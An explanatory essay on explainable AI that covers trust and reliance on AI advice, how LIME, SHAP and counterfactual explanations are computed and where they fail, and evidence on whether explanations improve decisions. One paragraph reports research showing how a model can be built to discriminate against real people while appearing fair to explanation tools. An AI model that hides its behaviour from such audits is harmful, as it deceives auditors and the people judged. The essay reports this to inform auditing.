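# AI explanations, trust and the burden of judgement

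## What an AI explanation is for, and how trust differs from reliance

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. An explanation is information that comes with an output to show why the system produced it. As early as the 1970s, MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most systems now learn from data instead, and what they learn is usually a large set of numbers that even their designers cannot read as rules. These systems still advise on loans, diagnoses, welfare checks and students' grades, and the people who use them or are affected by them increasingly expect reasons.

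Suppose a university buys a system that predicts which students will drop out. The system flags a second-year student and lists three reasons: she hasn't logged in to the course site for 19 days, her marks are lower than last term, and she paid a fee late. Her tutor reads the flag and has to decide whether to step in. The tutor is the decision-maker, the person who receives the AI's advice and decides. The student is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The other parties are the university, the institution that relies on this arrangement, and the company that developed the system.

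All four might say they want the flag explained, but they would mean different things. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 100 publications to list what each group hopes to get from explanations. Developers want to find faults and improve performance. People who use a system's advice want it to be usable, and want to know how far to trust it. People the system affects want fair and ethical treatment. The organisation that deploys the system wants staff to accept it and wants to stay within the law. Regulators, a fifth group, want to know whom to hold accountable. Most of the publications asserted without evidence that explanations would deliver these things.

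*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality auditors and regulators need may conflict with the simplicity end users want, or with a manager's wish to build trust. An older scheme, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), made such conflicts hard to see. In its example, an insurance company uses an AI tool to decide whom to cover and at what price, and the employee operating the tool, the company's director and the client all belong to one community of "users". But the client may want grounds to complain, which the director has little reason to supply.

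### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the system flagged this student. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance how heavily it weighs attendance against marks. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, make much the same distinction for lawyers, between "subject-based" and "model-based" explanations. One person may need both at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when first learning to use it, and its reasoning about a particular patient when treating them. The student needs the local explanation to dispute her own flag, and the global one to find out whether the system counts late fees against everybody, which would weigh most on poorer students.

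Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly. If the system gave two points for a fortnight without logins and one for a late payment, and flagged anyone with three points, that rule would be the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step, after a more complicated model has given its output. That step may produce a feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output ("if she had logged in last week, she would not have been flagged"). A language model can also write a rationale, which is an explanation in ordinary prose.

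A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate step, so it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed, while plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a reader. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI in government agencies, describes how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A system denies a benefit claim and cites factors that did not determine the result, or evidence that is not in the record, and agencies and courts may then accept the explanation. The paper proposes checking the cited evidence against the record and testing claims about what drove a decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

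Our tutor can judge whether an explanation is plausible. She can see that falling marks are a sensible reason to worry about a student, but she cannot tell from the list whether the model responded to those marks or to the student's postcode. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, also point out that either a prediction or its explanation can be correct when the other is wrong.

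### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the automation researchers Lee and See. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) emphasizes the vulnerability, which a trusting person is willing to accept. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, ask people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale.

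Trustworthiness belongs to the system or institution and concerns whether it deserves trust. The word is popular but loosely defined. Langer and colleagues observe that the European Commission's expert group on AI called for trustworthy systems and said they should be lawful, ethical and robust, but did not settle on a common definition. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. An explanation can directly help people learn whether a system is fair, but it makes the system fairer only if somebody acts on what they find.

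Reliance is what a person does with the advice, and an observer can count it. A person can have either trust or reliance without the other. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, state that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds the wish to save time and reduce workload. For example, a tutor with forty flags to clear before lunch may accept them all despite having a low opinion of the system. So a survey showing higher trust is weak evidence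 about how staff use the advice, and a log full of acceptances is weak evidence that they trust it.

### Following and rejecting advice

When a system gives yes-or-no advice and a person follows or rejects it, four outcomes are possible.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision: underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision: overreliance | Correct decision |

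Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Earlier research on automation, starting with Parasuraman and Riley (1997), called these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives this as one common definition but warns that researchers have not settled on what the term means.

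Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but a person may also follow wrong advice because she is tired or cannot check it.

When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong AI advice ends up with the correct one. But a doctor choosing among a dozen diagnoses may reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. Error recovery means both rejecting wrong AI advice and reaching the correct answer.

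The table doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. If the tutor had already decided to call the student in, she is still counted as having followed the flag. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a decision before showing them the advice. They then measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues see the appeal of this method but keep to the simpler set-up of showing the advice from the start, since many workplaces have no separate human decision beforehand and a first answer may anchor the second.

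Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for a person who follows more advice in total than the system gets right. That usage can mislead, because someone who follows 80 of 100 outputs from a system that is right 80 times looks perfectly calibrated by the total, but could have followed all 20 of the wrong ones. Counting case by case, as the table does, avoids this problem.

### A hundred cases

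To see why the counting matters, suppose the dropout system is right in 80 of 100 cases. The tutor first reviews these cases with only the system's flags, then reviews 100 comparable cases with an explanation attached to each.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 76 | 79 |
| Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs followed (overreliance) | 15 | 18 |
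| Wrong outputs rejected | 5 | 2 |
| **All outputs followed** | **91** | **97** |
| **Correct decisions** | **81** | **81** |

Correct decisions are the right outputs the tutor followed plus the wrong outputs the tutor rejected, which gives 76 + 5 = 81 in the first column and 79 + 2 = 81 in the second. Acceptance rises from 91 to 97 but accuracy stays the same, because the explanations led the tutor to accept three more right outputs and three more wrong ones.

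A university that wanted its staff to accept the system can report this result as a success, and the developer can correctly say that underreliance fell by three quarters. A student whose case was among the 18 will see it differently. The two kinds of error also may not be equally harmful, though each counts as one mistake when accuracy is measured. Following a false alarm means an unnecessary meeting, while following a false all-clear may leave a struggling student without help.

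The tutor also has less room to correct the system. A tutor who rejects nine outputs could catch at most nine of the system's 20 errors and reach 89 correct decisions. One who rejects three could catch at most three and reach 83. Accepting every output unread would have given 80 correct decisions, so in both columns the tutor's reading and deliberation add only one correct decision in a hundred.

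*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell one case from another, and measures the loss from failings in each. The numbers above look like a change in how often the tutor follows advice. She accepts both right and wrong outputs more readily, and nothing suggests that she has got better at telling them apart.

A definition of appropriate reliance can hide this too. Schemmer and colleagues propose calling reliance appropriate when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. If the tutor would score below 81 unaided, both columns meet that standard, including the one in which she follows 18 of the 20 wrong outputs. The standard is reasonable for an organisation choosing between a person, a machine and the two together. The four separate counts are more useful for judging what an explanation did,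 but researchers don't always report them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance.

### Two claims about explanations

The usual argument for explaining AI advice is that **explanations let people judge when to trust it**. Fok and Weld describe the hope behind much of the research, that decision-makers who can see a system's reasoning will follow its advice selectively instead of blindly. For example, an explanation could let the tutor apply a fact that the system lacks. If she reads "no logins for 19 days" and remembers that the student is on a hospital placement with no coursework online, she can dismiss the flag.

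For this to happen regularly, the system's errors must follow a pattern that a person can recognise. Schemmer and colleagues note that if errors are purely random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to follow the system always or never, depending on whether it performs better than the person on average. The stated reason must also be faithful. If the missing logins had little to do with the flag, the tutor has rebutted a reason that wasn't behind it. Schemmer and colleagues also take seriously a rival prediction that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and follow more of the system's advice, both right and wrong. The hundred cases above illustrate that outcome.

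The opposing claim is that **explanations leave people with checking that the institution should have done**. Edwards and Veale make this argument about decision subjects, writing that a right to an explanation puts a "heavy onus on users to challenge bad decisions". They add that an explanation may not help even those who obtain one, because bias often becomes visible only across everyone the system has judged. The student can't tell from her own list of reasons whether the system wrongly flags late payers twice as often as other students. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives an illusion of remedy without improving anything.

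Schoeffer and colleagues describe how researchers and policymakers have often wanted a human decision-maker as a last defence against AI failures, assuming that person can correct them. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) illustrates how demanding this can be for a school. It calls for teachers and students to understand privacy policies and give feedback to improve the system, and for students to have enough AI literacy to tell useful outputs from biased or inaccurate ones.

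*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes moving this work to domain experts, who would verify a system's outputs. Everyone else would rely on those experts, much as they rely on other certified professionals, without needing to understand how the system works. If the experts test the dropout system as a whole, they can establish that it is right 80 times in 100. That is useful to the tutor, but she still has to find the 20 cases it gets wrong. If the experts check every flag instead, the university has to pay them to do the tutors' work a second time.

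Both claims can be true, since an explanation might help a tutor who knows her students and burden a student who knows nothing about the system. Testing the first claim requires the four counts, both with and without explanations. The second depends on facts outside that table, such as whether the tutor has the time and records to check a stated reason, whether her department would back her if she overruled the system, and what the law already requires the university to check itself.

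## How explanations are computed, and what they cannot show

Post-hoc explanations, such as the tutor's three reasons for a flag, usually come from experiments on the model. A program alters the student's record, runs the altered versions through the model, and summarises how the predicted risk changed. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, which are among the best-known methods, all work this way. They differ in which alterations they try and how they summarise the results, and those choices limit what a reader can learn from the explanation.

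### LIME: a simple model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME relies on the fact that a complicated model can behave simply over a small range, much as a curved road looks straight for a few metres.

LIME first rewrites the student's record as features that it can switch on or off, such as "many absences" or "late fee". It then makes thousands of copies of the record, each with a random selection of features switched off, and obtains the model's predicted risk for every copy. Copies that resemble the real record get more weight. Finally, it fits a short weighted sum to the results, and the weights in that sum become the scores that the tutor sees. Formally, LIME looks for

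$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the student's record, $f$ is the dropout model, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. "Arg min" means the candidate that makes the total on the right as small as possible. That total has two parts:

- $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$ measures how badly the candidate imitates the model. For each altered copy, LIME squares the gap between the two outputs and multiplies it by $\pi_x$, the weight for closeness to the real record.
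- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In their text experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation with more than a fixed number of words, which simply caps the length.

LIME can expose faults in a classifier that its accuracy figure does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

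Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where the method fails. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole image, so no explanation based on which patches are present can describe it. And if a model's output is highly nonlinear even for inputs similar to the one being explained, no weighted sum will fit it. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing the user the result.

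Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same student can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method "fairly robust" to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Somebody also has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and nothing about the student determines that choice.

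### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. Shapley values are a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the predicted risk for this student and the model's average prediction. The score for feature $i$ is

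$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The square bracket contains the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the average change in the prediction from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orderings.

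Suppose that the dropout model uses only absences and grades.

| What the model knows about the student | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| Absences only | 0.30 |
| Grades only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding absences first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20, and adding grades then raises it by 0.30. Adding grades first raises the risk by 0.10, and adding absences then raises it by 0.40. The average for absences is (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30, and for grades it is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. The two averages sum to the full rise of 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60.

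Absences alone add 0.20 and grades alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 appears only when the student has both problems. SHAP splits it evenly between the two features, so a tutor who sees 0.30 for absences and 0.20 for grades cannot tell that the combination mattered.

Lundberg and Lee give a mathematical argument for dividing the rise this way. They require that the scores add up to the prediction, that a missing feature scores zero, and that a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution. They prove that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee them. With the same four risks, for example, LIME can try all four possible versions of the record, and its scores depend on how much weight it gives to each.

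| Method | Absences | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| LIME, with weights of 1 for the real record, 0.5 with one feature removed and 0.25 with both removed | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| LIME, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct (the totals may differ by 0.01 from rounding). Each row is the correct answer to a slightly different question about the same model and student.

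Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With two features there are four groups to test, and with 20 there are more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, so SHAP approximates the values.

Most models cannot accept a blank. To estimate the risk with "absences only", the software has to fill in grades from other students and average the results. Ideally those students would have a similar number of absences, but a common shortcut assumes that the features are independent and draws grades from everybody. The software then runs the model on students who missed forty classes and came top of the year. Few such students exist, so the model had little data to learn from, but the explanation still includes its guesses about them.

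### Counterfactual search: a small change that flips the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a nearby version of their own record that would have led to a different result. They leave the model $f$ fixed and search for an altered record $x'$ that solves

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\underset{\lambda}{\max}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

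The target $y'$ is the output the person wants, such as a risk score just below the level that triggers a flag. The squared term grows with the gap between the altered record's output and that target, and $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the altered record and the real one. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to reaching the target relative to staying close to the real record. In practice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

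The explanation then depends mostly on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically vary on it, and adding up the results. This makes absences and marks comparable, and it favours explanations that change only a few features.

Suppose our student has 12 absences and an average mark of 52, and the model would no longer flag her if she had either 9 absences or a mark of 57. If students typically vary by 4 absences and 8 marks, cutting three absences is a distance of 0.75 and gaining five marks is 0.63, so the program reports the marks, which are the shorter distance. If the university instead uses figures from a department where absences vary by 6, the first distance becomes 0.5 and the program reports the absences, even though the student and the model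 are the same.

A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance measure ignored the features' different scales, the search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. It also returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1.

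After the researchers rescaled the distance and restricted race to its two real values, the results made sense. In one, a student would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. That was evidence that the network treated Black students differently. But Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

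Counterfactuals have one clear advantage over LIME, which is that they are exactly true of the model and not approximations. Anybody with access to the model can run the altered record and confirm that the output changes. But counterfactuals describe only the model. The search treats features as independent, so it may suggest five more marks with attendance unchanged, although the student might need to attend more to gain them. Wachter and colleagues defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to create and to explain to lay people.

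### What the scores leave out

In the earlier example, the SHAP scores were 0.30 for absences and 0.20 for grades. Suppose the system flags anyone whose risk is at least 0.50. The model's estimate is 0.20 without the absences and 0.30 without the grades, so removing either one clears the flag. A student who reads the scores as a ranking would wrongly conclude that she must deal with her absences and that improving her grades would not be enough.

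Even the 0.20 figure doesn't show what would happen if she came to class. It is the model's average estimate when given her grades but not her attendance. If she changed her attendance, the model would still be given a specific number of absences, and the four risks in the table don't show what it would estimate for 11 absences or 9. To find out, she needs a counterfactual or permission to try her own numbers.

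The scores also can't show whether 0.60 is correct, because every figure in the calculation came from the model. If the student is on a hospital placement and her true risk is 0.05, the scores still add up exactly to a rise that the model should not have predicted.

These explanations also don't show that absences cause students to drop out. A student may be missing classes because she is ill or works night shifts. Her absences can help the model predict that she will leave even if forcing her to attend would not keep her there. The score "absences: 0.30" measures how much her absences contributed to the prediction, so a tutor can't infer from it how to help her.

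### Disagreement, manipulation and impossibility

Those limits apply even when a method works as intended. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers also found several ways that explanations can misdescribe the model.

**Methods disagree about the same prediction.** For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the person. Differences in the numbers mattered less to them, since LIME and SHAP scores are on different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the refusal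 in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If one method's top three features are, in order, absences, grades and a late fee, and another's are the late fee, absences and postcode, their feature agreement is two thirds. Their rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position, is zero. The researchers found that disagreement was common across four datasets, six explanation methods and eight models.

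They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Even specialists often couldn't settle which list of reasons was right, and a tutor who sees only one list can't know that another exists.

**A developer can design a model to make its explanations misleading.** LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can discriminate against real applicants but not on the artificial records. The explanation then describes the non-discriminatory behaviour. This matters most when the institution that wants to defend a decision also supplies the explanation. An outside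 auditor would have to test the model on real cases instead.

**Some image explanations barely depend on the model.** A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested these maps by replacing a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, which erases what the network had learned. A faithful map should then change completely. With some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, the maps looked almost the same as before because they were largely tracing edges in the image. Other methods passed the test. The results show that a doctor can't tell a good map from a bad one by checking whether it highlights something sensible.

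**Some explanation methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model.** In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) studied methods that give each input feature a score. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, such scores can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near a particular case.

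The dropout example illustrates why. Two different models could both produce the four risks in the table. In one, each missed class adds a little to the predicted risk, while in the other, risk stays flat between 5 and 20 absences and then jumps. Both give absences a Shapley value of 0.30. A student with 12 absences who wants to know if attending one more class would help gets the same score from each, though the right answers differ. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then testing the model on it directly. Rerunning the student's record with 11 absences answers her question in one step.

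### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

The earlier results mostly concern whether explanations are faithful, while research from 2026 examines what happens when they are. If an explanation described the model perfectly, could the student use it to show that the flag was a mistake?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods cannot give a person sufficient grounds to contest a decision. They start from an older idea, that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense, and prove the extent to which this can work for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Anchors finds a short set of conditions that nearly always leads to the same output in similar cases.

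The student learns from a counterfactual explanation that the system would not have flagged her if she had had 11 absences instead of 12. She objects that two students who differ by one absence should get the same result. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the explanation does not show which. Perhaps she should not have been flagged, or perhaps the student with 11 absences should have been flagged too.

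The result for LIME is weaker still. Suppose the explanation shows that better grades raise a student's predicted risk, when we would expect them to lower it. If that common-sense expectation is right, the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere near this student, provided that LIME's simple model fits well enough. The decision about her may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models are wrong somewhere, so she learns little about her own case from an error nearby. Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender may have good reason to treat two nearly identical applicants differently if one is 17 and the other 18.

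They propose three other kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision:

- **Equally good models that disagree.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the university trains 100 equally defensible models and 70 flag the student while 30 do not. Whichever answer her data really supports, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. So there is at least a 30% chance that a model picked at random from this group is wrong, assuming that her record is accurate.
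- **Wrong data.** If the system recorded 12 absences and she can prove that she had 4, the university can run the correct record and see whether the flag disappears. This assumes that the model itself is sound.
- **Relevant facts that the model never had.** The hospital placement is an example. So are the drafts and version history that a student accused of cheating might show to a professor.

A student cannot get any of this from a list of feature scores. She would need to see her data, try alternative inputs, submit new evidence, and know how often comparable models disagree about her. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that providing this would be costly and might expose trade secrets. Even if the models agreed, that wouldn't prove the flag right, because they could all share the same mistake. The paper covers only factual errors and deliberately leaves aside unfair decisions.

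Counterfactuals can do more when a decision is unfair. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a rejected job applicant who learns that he would have got the job if he were white. That alone may be enough to demand a review. They require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, not enough evidence to reverse the decision. This is a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues set, so the two papers are compatible.

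Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of any one decision. The same applicant might also have succeeded with another year of experience, and an employer would much rather tell him that. Huang and Grote call this kind of selective disclosure "explanation hacking". Checking thoroughly for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because a model may reject a woman of colour and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. With ten protected yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to try.

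Counterfactuals are also a clumsy way to find data errors. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is out of date. She would discover the error only if the counterfactual she received happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. The bank could simply show her the record and ask if it was right.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. Without a limit, someone might ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or uncover other people's private information. Letting people choose the questions would make it harder for an institution to pick a convenient explanation, but the person or the caseworker would need to know what to ask.

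### The case for interpretable models

An institution could avoid the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read. Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. If the explanation matched in every case, it could replace the model entirely.

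*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* builds the same dilemma into its definitions, under which any explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is too strong for counterfactuals, which are incomplete but which anyone with access to the model can verify. It fits LIME better, because Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation often cannot match a model completely unless it is a full description of that model, so they aim only for a match near one case.

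Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or credit histories, she argues that carefully built simple models often do as well as complex ones. Her main example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and past offences to predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She also argues that when many models are equally good, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough for people to read. Lundberg and Lee assume that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. Rudin's position is easier to defend for a student's attendance record than for an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

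If a university used the previous section's points system for missed logins and late payments, a flagged student could redo the sum and see that her late payment took her to the three points that trigger a flag. Everyone would know that this was the real reason, and she could object that paying late is a sign of poverty rather than of being about to leave.

But she still can't tell from the rule whether it is right. Another rule, just as readable and accurate, might clear her. A rule can also look fair without being fair. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which restricting algorithms mainly to features that people considered fair made them less accurate and slightly more racially biased. Krishna and colleagues mention an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models left people less able to notice and correct the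 models' mistakes.

An explanation can also be too long to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no user can be expected to understand a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of features, even if every weight is shown. A tutor with forty flags to clear could check a sum with two terms, but probably not one with two hundred. Even the short rule only shows her how the system reached three points. To learn whether three is the right threshold, the university has to track students who scored two, three and four, and count how many left.

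## Whether explanations lead to more accurate decisions

Even an explanation that describes the model imperfectly could help a tutor if it made her look harder at the flags most likely to be wrong. Researchers test whether explanations improve accuracy by giving people a task with known answers and counting how many they get right. Some participants work unaided, some see the AI's output, and some see the output with an explanation. The difference in accuracy between the last two groups shows the effect of the explanations. If researchers instead compare the explanation group with unaided participants, they also count the effect of the output itself, which can make explanations look far more useful than they are.

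Haag (2026) made both comparisons in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles.

### The pooled results

The studies used tasks of different difficulty, so a gain of three percentage points might be large in one and trivial in another. To put them on one scale, Haag used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores:

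$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average with explanations} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

Suppose that tutors who see only the dropout system's flags get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If tutors who also see explanations average 71%, the SMD is 1/10, or 0.1. (Haag used a version called Hedges' *g*, which corrects a tendency of very small studies to overstate effects.)

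| Comparison | Participants | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.52 would mean that people with AI and explanations made about five more correct decisions in a hundred than unaided people. The 0.09 would mean about one more than people who had only the AI's output. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI and explanations would score higher than a random unaided person about 64% of the time, and higher than a random person with only the AI's output about 53% of the time. For two groups that performed equally, the figure would be 50%.

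Most of the benefit comes from the AI's output. A supplier that tested its AI with explanations only against unaided staff could report the larger figure, but that figure would be almost no evidence of whether the explanations helped.

### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated how much flaws in each study's design or reporting might have distorted its result. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were not describing how participants were assigned to groups and excluding people after the experiment had begun. Such exclusions can skew the comparison between groups. If researchers drop participants who rushed, and long explanations cause more people to rush, the people left in the explanation group will be unusually careful.

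For AI with explanations against AI without them, the estimated benefit rises with the risk of bias:

| Risk of bias | SMD | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High | 0.28 | Yes |

The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is compatible with no benefit or with a gain of a little over one decision in a hundred in the tutor example. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07, just short of statistical significance.

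Four studies are too few to say exactly how much poor methods inflate results. Haag also rated studies fairly leniently, counting a study as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance. But the benefit of having an AI at all was not smaller in the low-risk studies. Compared with no support, they gave an SMD of 0.62, which is higher than the overall average. The better studies therefore still support AI advice, but they weaken the case for adding explanations to it.

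A separate test found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

### Whether the type of explanation matters

The meta-analysis covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. The last type shows similar cases from the data, so the flagged student's tutor might see three earlier students who had similar records and left.

| Type of explanation | SMD against AI without explanations | 95% interval |
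|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag's test found no significant difference between the types of explanation, and their intervals overlap heavily. Only feature attributions have a statistically significant benefit, but this doesn't show that they work best, because the results for examples and counterfactuals are too imprecise to rank the three types.

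The counterfactual row also includes Anchors, the short sets of conditions described in the previous section. The row shows only whether counterfactuals help a decision-maker classify cases correctly. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for the people affected by a decision, and a counterfactual could be useful to a student without making her tutor more accurate.

### What the average hides

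A small benefit seems to be typical, so the pooled effect of 0.09 doesn't appear to come from explanations helping in some places and harming in others. Haag estimates that about half of the variation between results is more than chance would produce, but most of that excess comes from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the results are fairly consistent and average 0.10.

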